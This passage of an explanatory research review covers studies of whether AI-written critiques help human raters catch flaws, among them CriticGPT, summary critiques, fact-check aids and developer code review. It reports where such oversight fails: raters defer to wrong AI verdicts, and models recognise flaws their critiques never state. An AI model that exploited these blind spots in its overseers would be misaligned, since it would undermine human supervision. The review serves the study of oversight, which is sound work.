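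Pairs of raters agreed about 75% of the time both on which of two summaries was better and on which of two critiques was more helpful. This suggests that critiques are not much easier to judge than the answers themselves, since raters would probably agree more often if they were. However, agreement is only an indirect sign of accuracy.

### Flaws a model can recognise but not explain

Critiques can help a rater only with flaws that the model puts into words. A model may assign a high probability that a summary is flawed but write a critique that misses the reason. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure the gap between a model's ability to recognise a bad answer and its ability to explain what is wrong with it.

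The researchers had the model write two summaries for the same question, then chose between them in two ways. To measure recognition, they kept the summary that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. To measure explanation, they had the model critique each summary once. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the problem was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less damaging critique. Other people then assessed the chosen summaries. If recognition led to better choices than critiques did, the model had probably detected something that its critiques left out.

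One measure of the choices was how often the chosen summary beat one drawn at random from the same pair. Guessing scores 50%. A perfect method scores only 75%, because half the time the random draw is the chosen summary itself, which counts as half a win.

Summaries chosen by the model's own judgement of which were flawed were better than those a person chose using the model's critiques, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise, but they also got better at recognising flaws. The person chose better after reading eight critiques of each summary instead of one, though apparently not enough to close the gap.

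The researchers repeated the measurement on artificial problems where a program could check both answers and critiques. On logic puzzles, the model was better at recognizing flawed answers than at explaining the flaws, but on addition and reading-comprehension tests it was worse. It can do worse at recognizing flawed answers because the program discards invalid critiques, while nothing corrects the model's own estimate that an answer is flawed.

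The model may have recognised poor summaries without detecting their specific flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could use a summary's style to identify which contractor wrote it, then infer from that contractor's record that the summary was probably poor. In that case, there would be no unstated criticism to extract. The verdicts on the chosen summaries were also an imperfect standard, because the main experiment had shown that the people who assessed them missed flaws.

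A test on pairs of honest and misleading summaries avoided the problem with human verdicts, because the researchers already knew which summary was misleading. They compared the model's direct estimate that a summary was flawed with an estimate based on how helpful the model predicted its best critique would be. Generating more critiques made the critique-based estimate more accurate, but it never matched the direct one and seemed to level off. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness predictions favoured petty criticisms over severe ones, which may partly explain the gap.

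A developer could show raters the model's direct estimate next to its critiques. This would give raters some of the missing information, but they couldn't check a number such as "80% likely to be flawed" against the text, as they can with a critique.

### Later studies of long answers and research reports

Among studies of long text, *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) has the best answer key. It concerns research reports written by AI systems that search the literature. The researchers asked specialists with PhD-level training, each of whom had published in the area of the report, to judge individual claims. Hidden among these were 143 claims with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of them, for instance by attributing a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the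 hidden claims correctly.

An AI agent then checked the same claims and gave a verdict on each, with its evidence and reasoning. Where it disagreed with the existing label, the specialist decided whether to change it. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after this first round. Two more rounds with stronger agents brought it to 85.3% and then 90.9%. The first round breaks down as follows:

| Before the specialist saw the agent's reasoning | Share of claims | Share where the specialist ended up right |
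|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | 0% |

The agent alone was right on about 73% of the claims, and specialists with its help did better than either did alone. When the specialists had been wrong and the agent was right, they accepted its correction in four out of five cases. When they had been right and the agent was wrong, they kept their answer slightly more often than that, so they were not simply deferring to it. No claim that both had got wrong was corrected, which is a limit on any aid that works by pointing out disagreements.

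But the improvement from 60.8% to 90.9% overstates what the agents' reasoning contributed. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, and about a third of all the expert time went into the later rounds, so specialists might have caught some of their mistakes on a second reading anyway. Also, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so someone who marked every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, more than the specialists did after the first round. Among the claims in the test set without planted errors, only 27% were unsupported. An aid that mainly made specialists more suspicious would therefore improve their accuracy on the hidden claims but reduce it on ordinary ones.

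Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*, which studied people judging answers outside their expertise. In one experiment, participants read long answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and could check them online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research the answers' claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

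In their other experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. Everyone could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but again not overall. Because GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, a 3-point loss on the questions it got right would cancel a 9-point gain on those it got wrong.

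These results don't contradict the summary experiment, because the raters received different kinds of help. With a critique, raters know where to look. Raters given advice on how to check an answer must still find the flaw themselves, and a pair of opposing arguments may not include one. Participants in the online experiment also had to search for evidence, while the summary raters had the whole source text. Critiques may work best when raters can settle each point quickly.

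Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who consulted a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. A person and a model can do well together this way without the person getting any better at finding the model's mistakes.

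Scientific peer review provides some evidence on critiques of much longer texts, though it mostly concerns what people think of the critiques. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and reviewers who gave feedback on AI-written reviews at a large AI conference valued them as thorough and actionable. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings of the papers, and warned that the reviews could mislead the people making decisions. The complaint about nitpicking fits the OpenAI finding that most of the additional flaws were minor. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent around three hours per paper comparing AI reviews with human ones, and noted anything that only an AI reviewer had caught. This is a demanding test of the critiques, but it doesn't test whether readers find more flaws with a critique than without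 one.

A very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that giving raters the same critique narrows the range of their scores, a drawback that flaw counts don't capture. Four people rated a conference paper on the basis of the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, this could be chance, but it's what one would expect if a shared critique directs everyone to the same issues and away from any it leaves out.

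None of these later studies repeats the 2022 design, which used separate groups of raters, critiques of particular flaws and a known flaw to find. *DeepFact* supports the general finding that people catch more planted errors in prose when a model gives them specific reasons to reconsider. The evidence for the size of the gain still comes only from the 2022 summary experiment, whose critic is now four years old. Today's critics are much more capable, but so are the models whose answers they criticise. The closest thing to a replication is OpenAI's own later work on code.

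### Which defects in a critique do most damage

Critiques can be wrong, incomplete or unhelpful. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which of these flaws matters most, although they measured the effect on trained models and not on raters. In their project, a model drafts a detailed description of a video, a trained person critiques it, and the model uses the critique to correct the draft. The team then trains another model on the drafts, critiques and corrections.

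To find out what makes a critique useful, the researchers had Google's Gemini model damage the human critiques in one of three ways. Suppose that a draft says a man is wearing white and the critique says he is "wearing black, not white". An inaccurate version says he is wearing blue. An incomplete version leaves the point out. An unconstructive version says only that he is not wearing white. The team trained a model on each damaged set and on critiques that Gemini had written itself:

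| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Picks the corrected caption | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, without the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini after seeing the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

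The middle column shows how often the trained model preferred the corrected caption to the draft, where guessing would score 50%. Inaccurate critiques lowered this score the most, leaving the model no better than guessing. Gemini's critiques did worse than human ones that named the error without giving the correction. The caption and critique scores are less informative because they measure how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-approved reference. A model trained on Gemini's critiques would score lower on these measures for writing in a different style.

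Cen and colleagues say that earlier projects, including the OpenAI summary study, often collected critiques that identified an error without saying how to fix it. The missing fix matters for a model that has to rewrite the text, but probably less for a rater, who only needs to know that the man is not wearing white. The other two defects might also rank differently for people. A rater who checks the video can reject the claim that the man is wearing blue, and may notice the mistake about his clothes in the process. If the critique leaves the point out, the rater has no prompt to look at his clothes.

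## Do model-written critiques help people review code?

Code is convenient for testing critiques because a reviewer can often check whether a bug is real by running the program. In 2024, OpenAI followed its summary experiment with a study of code review, in which contractors helped by a model critic wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. In a controlled experiment the same year, professional developers caught no more of the problems planted in the code when they were given a model-written review. Much of the difference probably comes from how good each critic was compared with the people it was meant to help.

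### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues' critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family of models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Given a request and an answer, it quotes the passages it flags as problems and comments on each. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, like ChatGPT, but mostly on code in which contractors had planted bugs.

A contractor began with a request and ChatGPT's answer. In an example from the paper, the request was for a Python function that makes a list of n lists, and the answer was right:

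`[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`

This makes a new empty list n times. The contractor replaced it with

`[ [] ] * n`

which looks like a shorter way to do the same thing. But it makes a single empty list and refers to it n times. Someone who used it to create three shopping lists and then added milk to the first would find milk on all three. The contractor also wrote down what was wrong, as if they had caught the bug while reviewing someone else's code.

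OpenAI wanted bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, so it gave contractors access to an existing critic and asked them to check that the critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs became harder for both researchers and critics to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, missed any serious problem, or included a trivial complaint or a hallucinated problem, and gave it an overall rating. The team trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic.

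Training on code with planted bugs seems to have improved the critics. Critics trained without this code did far worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this is because contractors agreed less about critiques when there was no known bug, which gave the reward model poorer training data.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a spurious one. In one example, ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, but also warned that opening files in read-only mode could create vulnerabilities, which greatly overstates the problem.

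To control this tradeoff, the team added a search that runs each time the critic reviews an answer. The critic has to quote a passage and comment on it, and it does so in four different ways. The search keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest and makes the critic continue each of them with another quotation. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest

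score = reward + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

Suppose one critique highlights two passages and has a reward of 1.0, while another highlights five and has a reward of 0.7. With a length modifier of 0.05, the short critique scores 1.1 and the long one 0.95. With a modifier of 0.2, the long critique scores higher, at 1.7 to 1.4. Developers can therefore choose more coverage or fewer spurious claims by changing the modifier, without retraining the critic. The standard setting in the study gave about four highlights per critique.

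The team also trained classifiers to recognise altered code. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still described the planted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had found the reverse with summaries, where their model could sometimes recognise a poor one without explaining what was wrong with it.

### What contractors gained from the critiques

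The experienced Python contractors described earlier, from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reviewed code with and without CriticGPT. They could run the code and look things up. In assisted reviews, the form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which the contractors could keep, edit or delete before adding their own.

Other contractors then compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. On natural bugs in ChatGPT's code, they preferred reviews as follows:

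| Comparison | First preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Ties count as half a win, so a critic that made no difference would score 50%. The first two figures each have a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the advantage over unaided contractors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between CriticGPT alone and a contractor with CriticGPT easily could be. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a public summary of the work, reports that people with CriticGPT outperform those without it 60% of the time. That figure measures how often the assisted review was preferred, and doesn't mean that assisted contractors caught 60% more bugs.

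Contractors also judged whether each review was comprehensive, meaning it left out no clear and serious problem. Assisted contractors wrote comprehensive reviews more often than unaided contractors, on both planted and natural bugs, but no more often than CriticGPT did alone. Their reviews contained fewer hallucinated problems than CriticGPT's critiques but more than unaided contractors' reviews.

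The way contractors used the critiques helps explain this. They often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own. They were mainly filtering the comments, which removes false alarms but can't find problems that CriticGPT missed.

According to McAleese and colleagues, unaided contractors did poorly mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular programming library and because some of the bugs were hard. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than the unaided contractors did. A contractor who adopts a critic's comments will therefore probably do better, even without inspecting the code any more carefully.

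The ratings of comprehensiveness are weaker evidence than the count of known bugs, because contractors agreed with each other less about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints than about whether it mentioned a particular bug. For a firmer test, the team used competition-style programming problems, whose solutions can be checked with automatic tests. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two ChatGPT solutions passed the tests and which failed, and they could not run the code. Showing them critiques of both solutions made only a small difference, which could have been due to chance.

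This result is discouraging because the test measured whether raters choose correctly, which is what matters for preference data. Saunders and colleagues also found no clear gain from model-written critiques when people compared summaries. But the competition test used an early critic without the search, and it was hard for any critic because the team had sampled ChatGPT many times to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, then gave the critic only one attempt at each solution.

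McAleese and colleagues also looked beyond code, in the check of "flawless" ChatGPT answers mentioned earlier. Reviewers substantially lowered the rating of 24% of answers after reading a critique and 6% without one, but the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, reviewers would have lowered the ratings of 6% of the total, no more than with ordinary second ratings, though with only a quarter as many answers to review. If it flagged three-quarters, the figure would be 18%. People would need to review the flagged answers without critiques to separate the effect of reading a critique from the critic's skill at choosing suspicious answers.

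Nobody trained a model on the assisted ratings, so the study doesn't show that CriticGPT's help leads to a model that writes better code.

### The experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested critiques on 29 professional programmers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The participants completed 72 reviews of small programs, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. The six programs were written by people, and each had a Java and a Python version. The researchers planted 48 issues across these 12 versions. At most about a third of the issues were functional bugs, such as using base 8 instead of base 16 to convert a number to hexadecimal. The rest, such as duplicated code and misleading comments, made the programs harder to maintain.

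The researchers compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers worked from scratch. In the second, they started with a review that ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote in response to a one-sentence request for a detailed review. In the third, they started with a complete and correct list of the planted issues. The researchers wrote this list, had ChatGPT reword it and told participants it was automatically generated.

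| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | — | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from it | — | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the finished review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes taken | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

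Developers with ChatGPT's review reported about four more issues than developers without it, but found the same share of the planted issues. They kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. (The averages in the table give 81%, which would happen if developers discarded a larger share of the issues in longer reviews.) Some of the issues they kept may not have been valid, and the experiment gives no false alarm rate.

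Much of the increase appears to have been in minor issues. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the additional ones that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for ChatGPT's additional ones. The two raters agreed only modestly, but their ratings support the researchers' conclusion that ChatGPT's help added low-severity issues and no high-severity ones.

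The supplied review also influenced where developers looked. Unaided reviewers commented on a wider range of lines and differed more from one another. On one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented, while three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues.

The help did not save time either. The two aided groups took longer on average, although the differences were not statistically significant. Even developers given a correct review had to read each comment and check it against the code.

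The experiment was small, so a useful gain remains possible. The researchers' best estimate is that ChatGPT's review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted issue. But for an issue that unaided developers find half the time, the 95% confidence interval for developers with the review runs from about 33% to 67%. The upper end is a gain of 17 percentage points, close to the 18 points in the OpenAI summary experiment.

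### Why the two studies reached different results

The two studies' critics differed greatly in quality relative to the reviewers. In the OpenAI study, the critic caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, so adopting its comments improved their reviews. In the developer experiment, ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted issues on average, slightly less than the 50% that developers typically found on their own. Developers who received a complete review found nearly all the planted issues. In both studies, people given a critique produced reviews about as good as the critique they received.

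A weaker critic could still help if it found issues that developers missed. Suppose developers find 50% of issues on their own, ChatGPT finds 42%, and the two overlap only by chance. Developers who kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments and searched as hard as before would then find 1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 71%. With ChatGPT's review, developers actually found about 50%, so either ChatGPT mostly caught issues they would have found anyway, or they searched less once they had its review. They commented on a narrower range of lines, which suggests that they searched less and that this was at least part of the reason.

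Other evidence also suggests that people and models notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 sets of proposed changes to public software projects. It made the same points as only 10% of the human reviewers' comments that the researchers could classify. It also raised many issues that the human reviewers hadn't, and about 40% of these were meaningful. Combining human and model reviews may therefore help a lot, provided that people still look for problems themselves and someone removes the roughly 60% of the model's additional issues that aren't meaningful.

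Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the developer has finished reviewing the code. Developers might not like this. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar try one tool that reviewed the code in advance and another that only answered questions. Most preferred the advance review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study recorded preferences, not errors caught, so it doesn't show whether the advance review also worked better.

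The two 2024 studies also used different reviewers, bugs and measures. OpenAI's contractors reviewed short pieces of code that often used unfamiliar libraries, while the developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines that required no special knowledge. OpenAI's contractors had planted bugs to fool a critic, whereas most of the issues in the other experiment concerned maintainability. OpenAI also asked people which review was better. If people had compared the developers' reviews in the same way, they might have preferred the ones written with ChatGPT's help, which were longer but contained no more of the planted issues.

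### Code reviewers in everyday use

Both of these critics are now old, and neither could explore a whole project or run its code, as current review agents can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max coding models. They consider CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use because OpenAI designed it for simpler tasks. In their tests, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms when it could access the project and run code.

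The deployed reviewer deliberately leaves some bugs unmentioned. Developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so the team wanted each comment to be worth the reader's time:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more. If the bug would take two hours to fix later, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 12% chance of being right. If the bug would take only six minutes to fix, the comment needs at least a 94% chance. This is why a good reviewer might report an uncertain security flaw but not a probable typo.

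For automatic checks used in training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance, catching as many errors as possible and tolerating false alarms. They give reasons for this choice but no experiment comparing the alternatives, and their recommendation is not about critiques shown to raters. The earlier CriticGPT study left open which balance would be best for training.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. (A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before adding it to a project.) Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of people's reactions to the comments were positive. These figures suggest that the comments are often useful, but they don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed or whether people would have found the same bugs without it. The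 team also reports that developers had to fix bugs less often after accepting a change, but gives no numbers or comparison group.

Other field studies are less favourable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects, covering 16 AI review tools. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Of the conversations that agents started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment. Adopted AI suggestions also increased code size and complexity more than adopted human suggestions did.

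Some of the other 83% of suggestions may still have been correct. Authors can usually ignore an automated tool, while a human reviewer can refuse to approve a change until the author deals with a comment. The 16.6% is also compatible with OpenAI's 52.7%, because OpenAI counted comments that led the author to change something, while Zhong and colleagues counted suggested changes that ended up in the finished project. They also studied many tools, not only OpenAI's.

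Company studies also found a mix of useful comments and wasted effort. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer on average to close. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* that nine developers at the company spent fifteen days trying a review tool based on small open models. Four said it saved them time, and two complained of factual mistakes.

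These studies show how developers use current tools, but they don't compare the share of known bugs developers find with and without the tools. The experiment with 29 developers made that comparison, but its critic was GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt. A current review agent would probably find far more than 42% of those planted issues, and developers' willingness to accept the complete review suggests they would benefit from such an agent. The complete review contained no false comments, so we don't know how much of a current agent's output developers would wrongly accept.

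### AI-written and human-written code

People who rate AI outputs review model-written code, but much of this evidence is about human-written code. The developer experiment used only human-written programs. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 99% of the conversations that an AI agent started were about human-written code. The CriticGPT study used code written by ChatGPT, but people had inserted some of the bugs. OpenAI's deployed reviewer checks both human-written and model-written code.

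Results from OpenAI's reviewer suggest that the difference could matter. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and after 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on its own model's code. But in a separate test on issues that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than of those in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. The test covered only known issues, and those in Codex's code may have been harder to find.

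People may also review more carefully when they know a model wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt it had supposedly received. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

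Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label had the largest effect on a 25-line passage, where it added about 15 seconds, or 60%, but it made little difference on very short passages. Many participants said they had been more careful, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure how thoroughly people scanned the code, did not change. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, since 14 said they had used the prompt.

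The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of these faults participants found. Their results therefore show that a label can attract attention, but not that it helps people catch errors. They also did not provide critiques.

That additional attention may not last in regular work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents in public projects over seven months. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

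Yu and colleagues think reviewers became used to approving the agents' work and inspected it less. But the agents were also updated during those months, and if their code improved, it would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Nobody measured how many bugs the approved code contained, so we can't tell which explanation is right. A company could test whether its reviewers are becoming less careful by planting known bugs in a small share of its agents' pull requests, tracking how many each reviewer catches over time, and removing the bugs before release.

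## What happens when the critique is wrong or misses the flaw?

Developers did well with a complete and correct review of their code, but an ordinary critique can report a problem that isn't there, as CriticGPT's sometimes did, or miss a real one. Raters over-rely on an aid when they follow it even though it is wrong, and how often they do this depends a lot on what the aid shows them.

### One fact-check shown in nine ways

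Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real users' conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one might be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. The answer key for each sentence was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking.

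The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The team selected them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, gave them a short tutorial and let them search the web.

The aid was a version of Gemini trained to check facts in steps. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, so if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%. Verdicts with higher confidence were more often correct.

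Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and unaided participants were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better than the AI. The team tested the aid on these hard sentences, where raters had the most to contribute and the AI was most likely to mislead them.

About 72 people took part in each of ten parallel experiments. One group worked unaided. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, ranging from search results alone to the whole fact-check with its confidence score. The last group saw two full fact-checks, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

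| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, with the confidence score | about 69% | 84% | about 45% |
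| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the study's regression results.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right but lost nothing when it was wrong. Showing just this evidence was the only form of help that produced a statistically significant improvement overall.

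Raters over-relied on the fact-check even though the team had tried to prevent it. The display carried warnings in several places that the fact-check could be misleading. Where it included a confidence score, the score for these sentences was low. In a further experiment, the team offered to double participants' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate where the AI was wrong than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

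Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, to about 53%. Showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant effect, but the result was too close to the threshold to conclude that doing so is safe.

Quotations may have worked better because raters had to draw their own conclusions from them. Or perhaps the quotations were often sound even when the AI's verdict was wrong, in which case raters got good evidence from a faulty fact-check. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their measure. To separate the two explanations, they would have to show raters misleading quotations. The results support hiding a weak model's conclusions, but they don't show that people can resist bad evidence.

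The accuracy figures also combine two kinds of AI mistake: passing a false sentence and flagging a true one. A rater who follows the AI misses an error in the first case and raises a false alarm in the second, and developers may care much more about one than the other.

Si, Goyal and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2023, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. According to Jain and colleagues, that study found that retrieved evidence avoided over-reliance in general fact-checking, while explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance but made people ignore more good advice. The DeepMind experiments showed that evidence still helps on sentences where the AI does worse than people.

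Going by the figures in the table, raters would be more accurate with the reasoning and verdict than with the quotations if the AI were right more than about three-quarters of the time. The team found that some fuller aids worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. But when the AI is right that often, a developer may do better to use its verdicts directly, since even aided raters were less accurate than the AI across the whole set.

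### Dividing the work by confidence

This suggests giving people only the items on which they do better than the AI. In what Jain and colleagues call confidence-based hybridisation, the AI's verdict stands when its confidence is above a threshold, and people rate the rest. With a threshold of 62%, the AI rated 1,638 sentences and people rated 280. When the majority vote of several unaided people decided each of the 280, accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

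The method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and if people's accuracy falls less than the AI's on items that are hard for the AI. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

When the people rating the hard sentences also saw search results and quotations, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%. This further gain of two points is less certain, because the 89.3% came from the first round and the 91.3% from a later one that was open to people who had taken part before. In a third round, unaided participants did much better than they had earlier. They were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, almost as often as individual participants with quotations in the previous round (75.1%). The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the whole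 fact-check with its confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

Developers often employ the same raters for months, so the third round is probably closer to their situation than the earlier rounds. An aid that helped newcomers in a trial may become useless or harmful as the raters improve. A company would notice this only if it kept testing the aid against an unaided group.

### Experts who disagree but keep their scores

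People who know the subject might be better at spotting a bad aid. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* with an AI judge of teaching videos and 12 people with teaching experience. The participants first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, marked how far they agreed, and could revise their own score.

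The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points and left the videos unaltered. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it. After the researchers removed changes that nobody could check from the video alone, 26 planted errors remained.

The experts marked disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. Their detection rate rose with the size of the error:

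| Size of the planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Even when the error was four points, the largest possible on a scale from 1 to 5, the experts failed to mark disagreement almost half the time.

The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert who had already given a video a sensible score had no reason to change it after seeing a bad one from the AI, so the low revision rate doesn't show that experts failed to act on errors they noticed. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors, or about 11 of 312 ratings, moved towards the planted score and away from the right one.

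The same reluctance limits what experts can gain when the AI is right. On scores the researchers had not altered, the experts' average distance from the answer key fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's judgements. One researcher had set that key after reading the AI's comments, which probably favours the AI. With keys based only on the experts' first scores, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group re-scored the videos without the AI, so some of the gain may also have come from looking at the scores a second time.

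In one case, a biology video said that DNA is copied during the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, when it is actually copied before division begins. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. An expert who ignored the AI's reasons would have left the error uncorrected, so a policy of distrusting the aid also carries a risk.

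### Showing arguments on both sides

Raters may also be less easily misled if the AI argues for several answers instead of recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. For each post, participants chose which provision of German criminal law it broke, such as the ban on hate speech or on public incitement to crime. A third of them worked unaided, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions.

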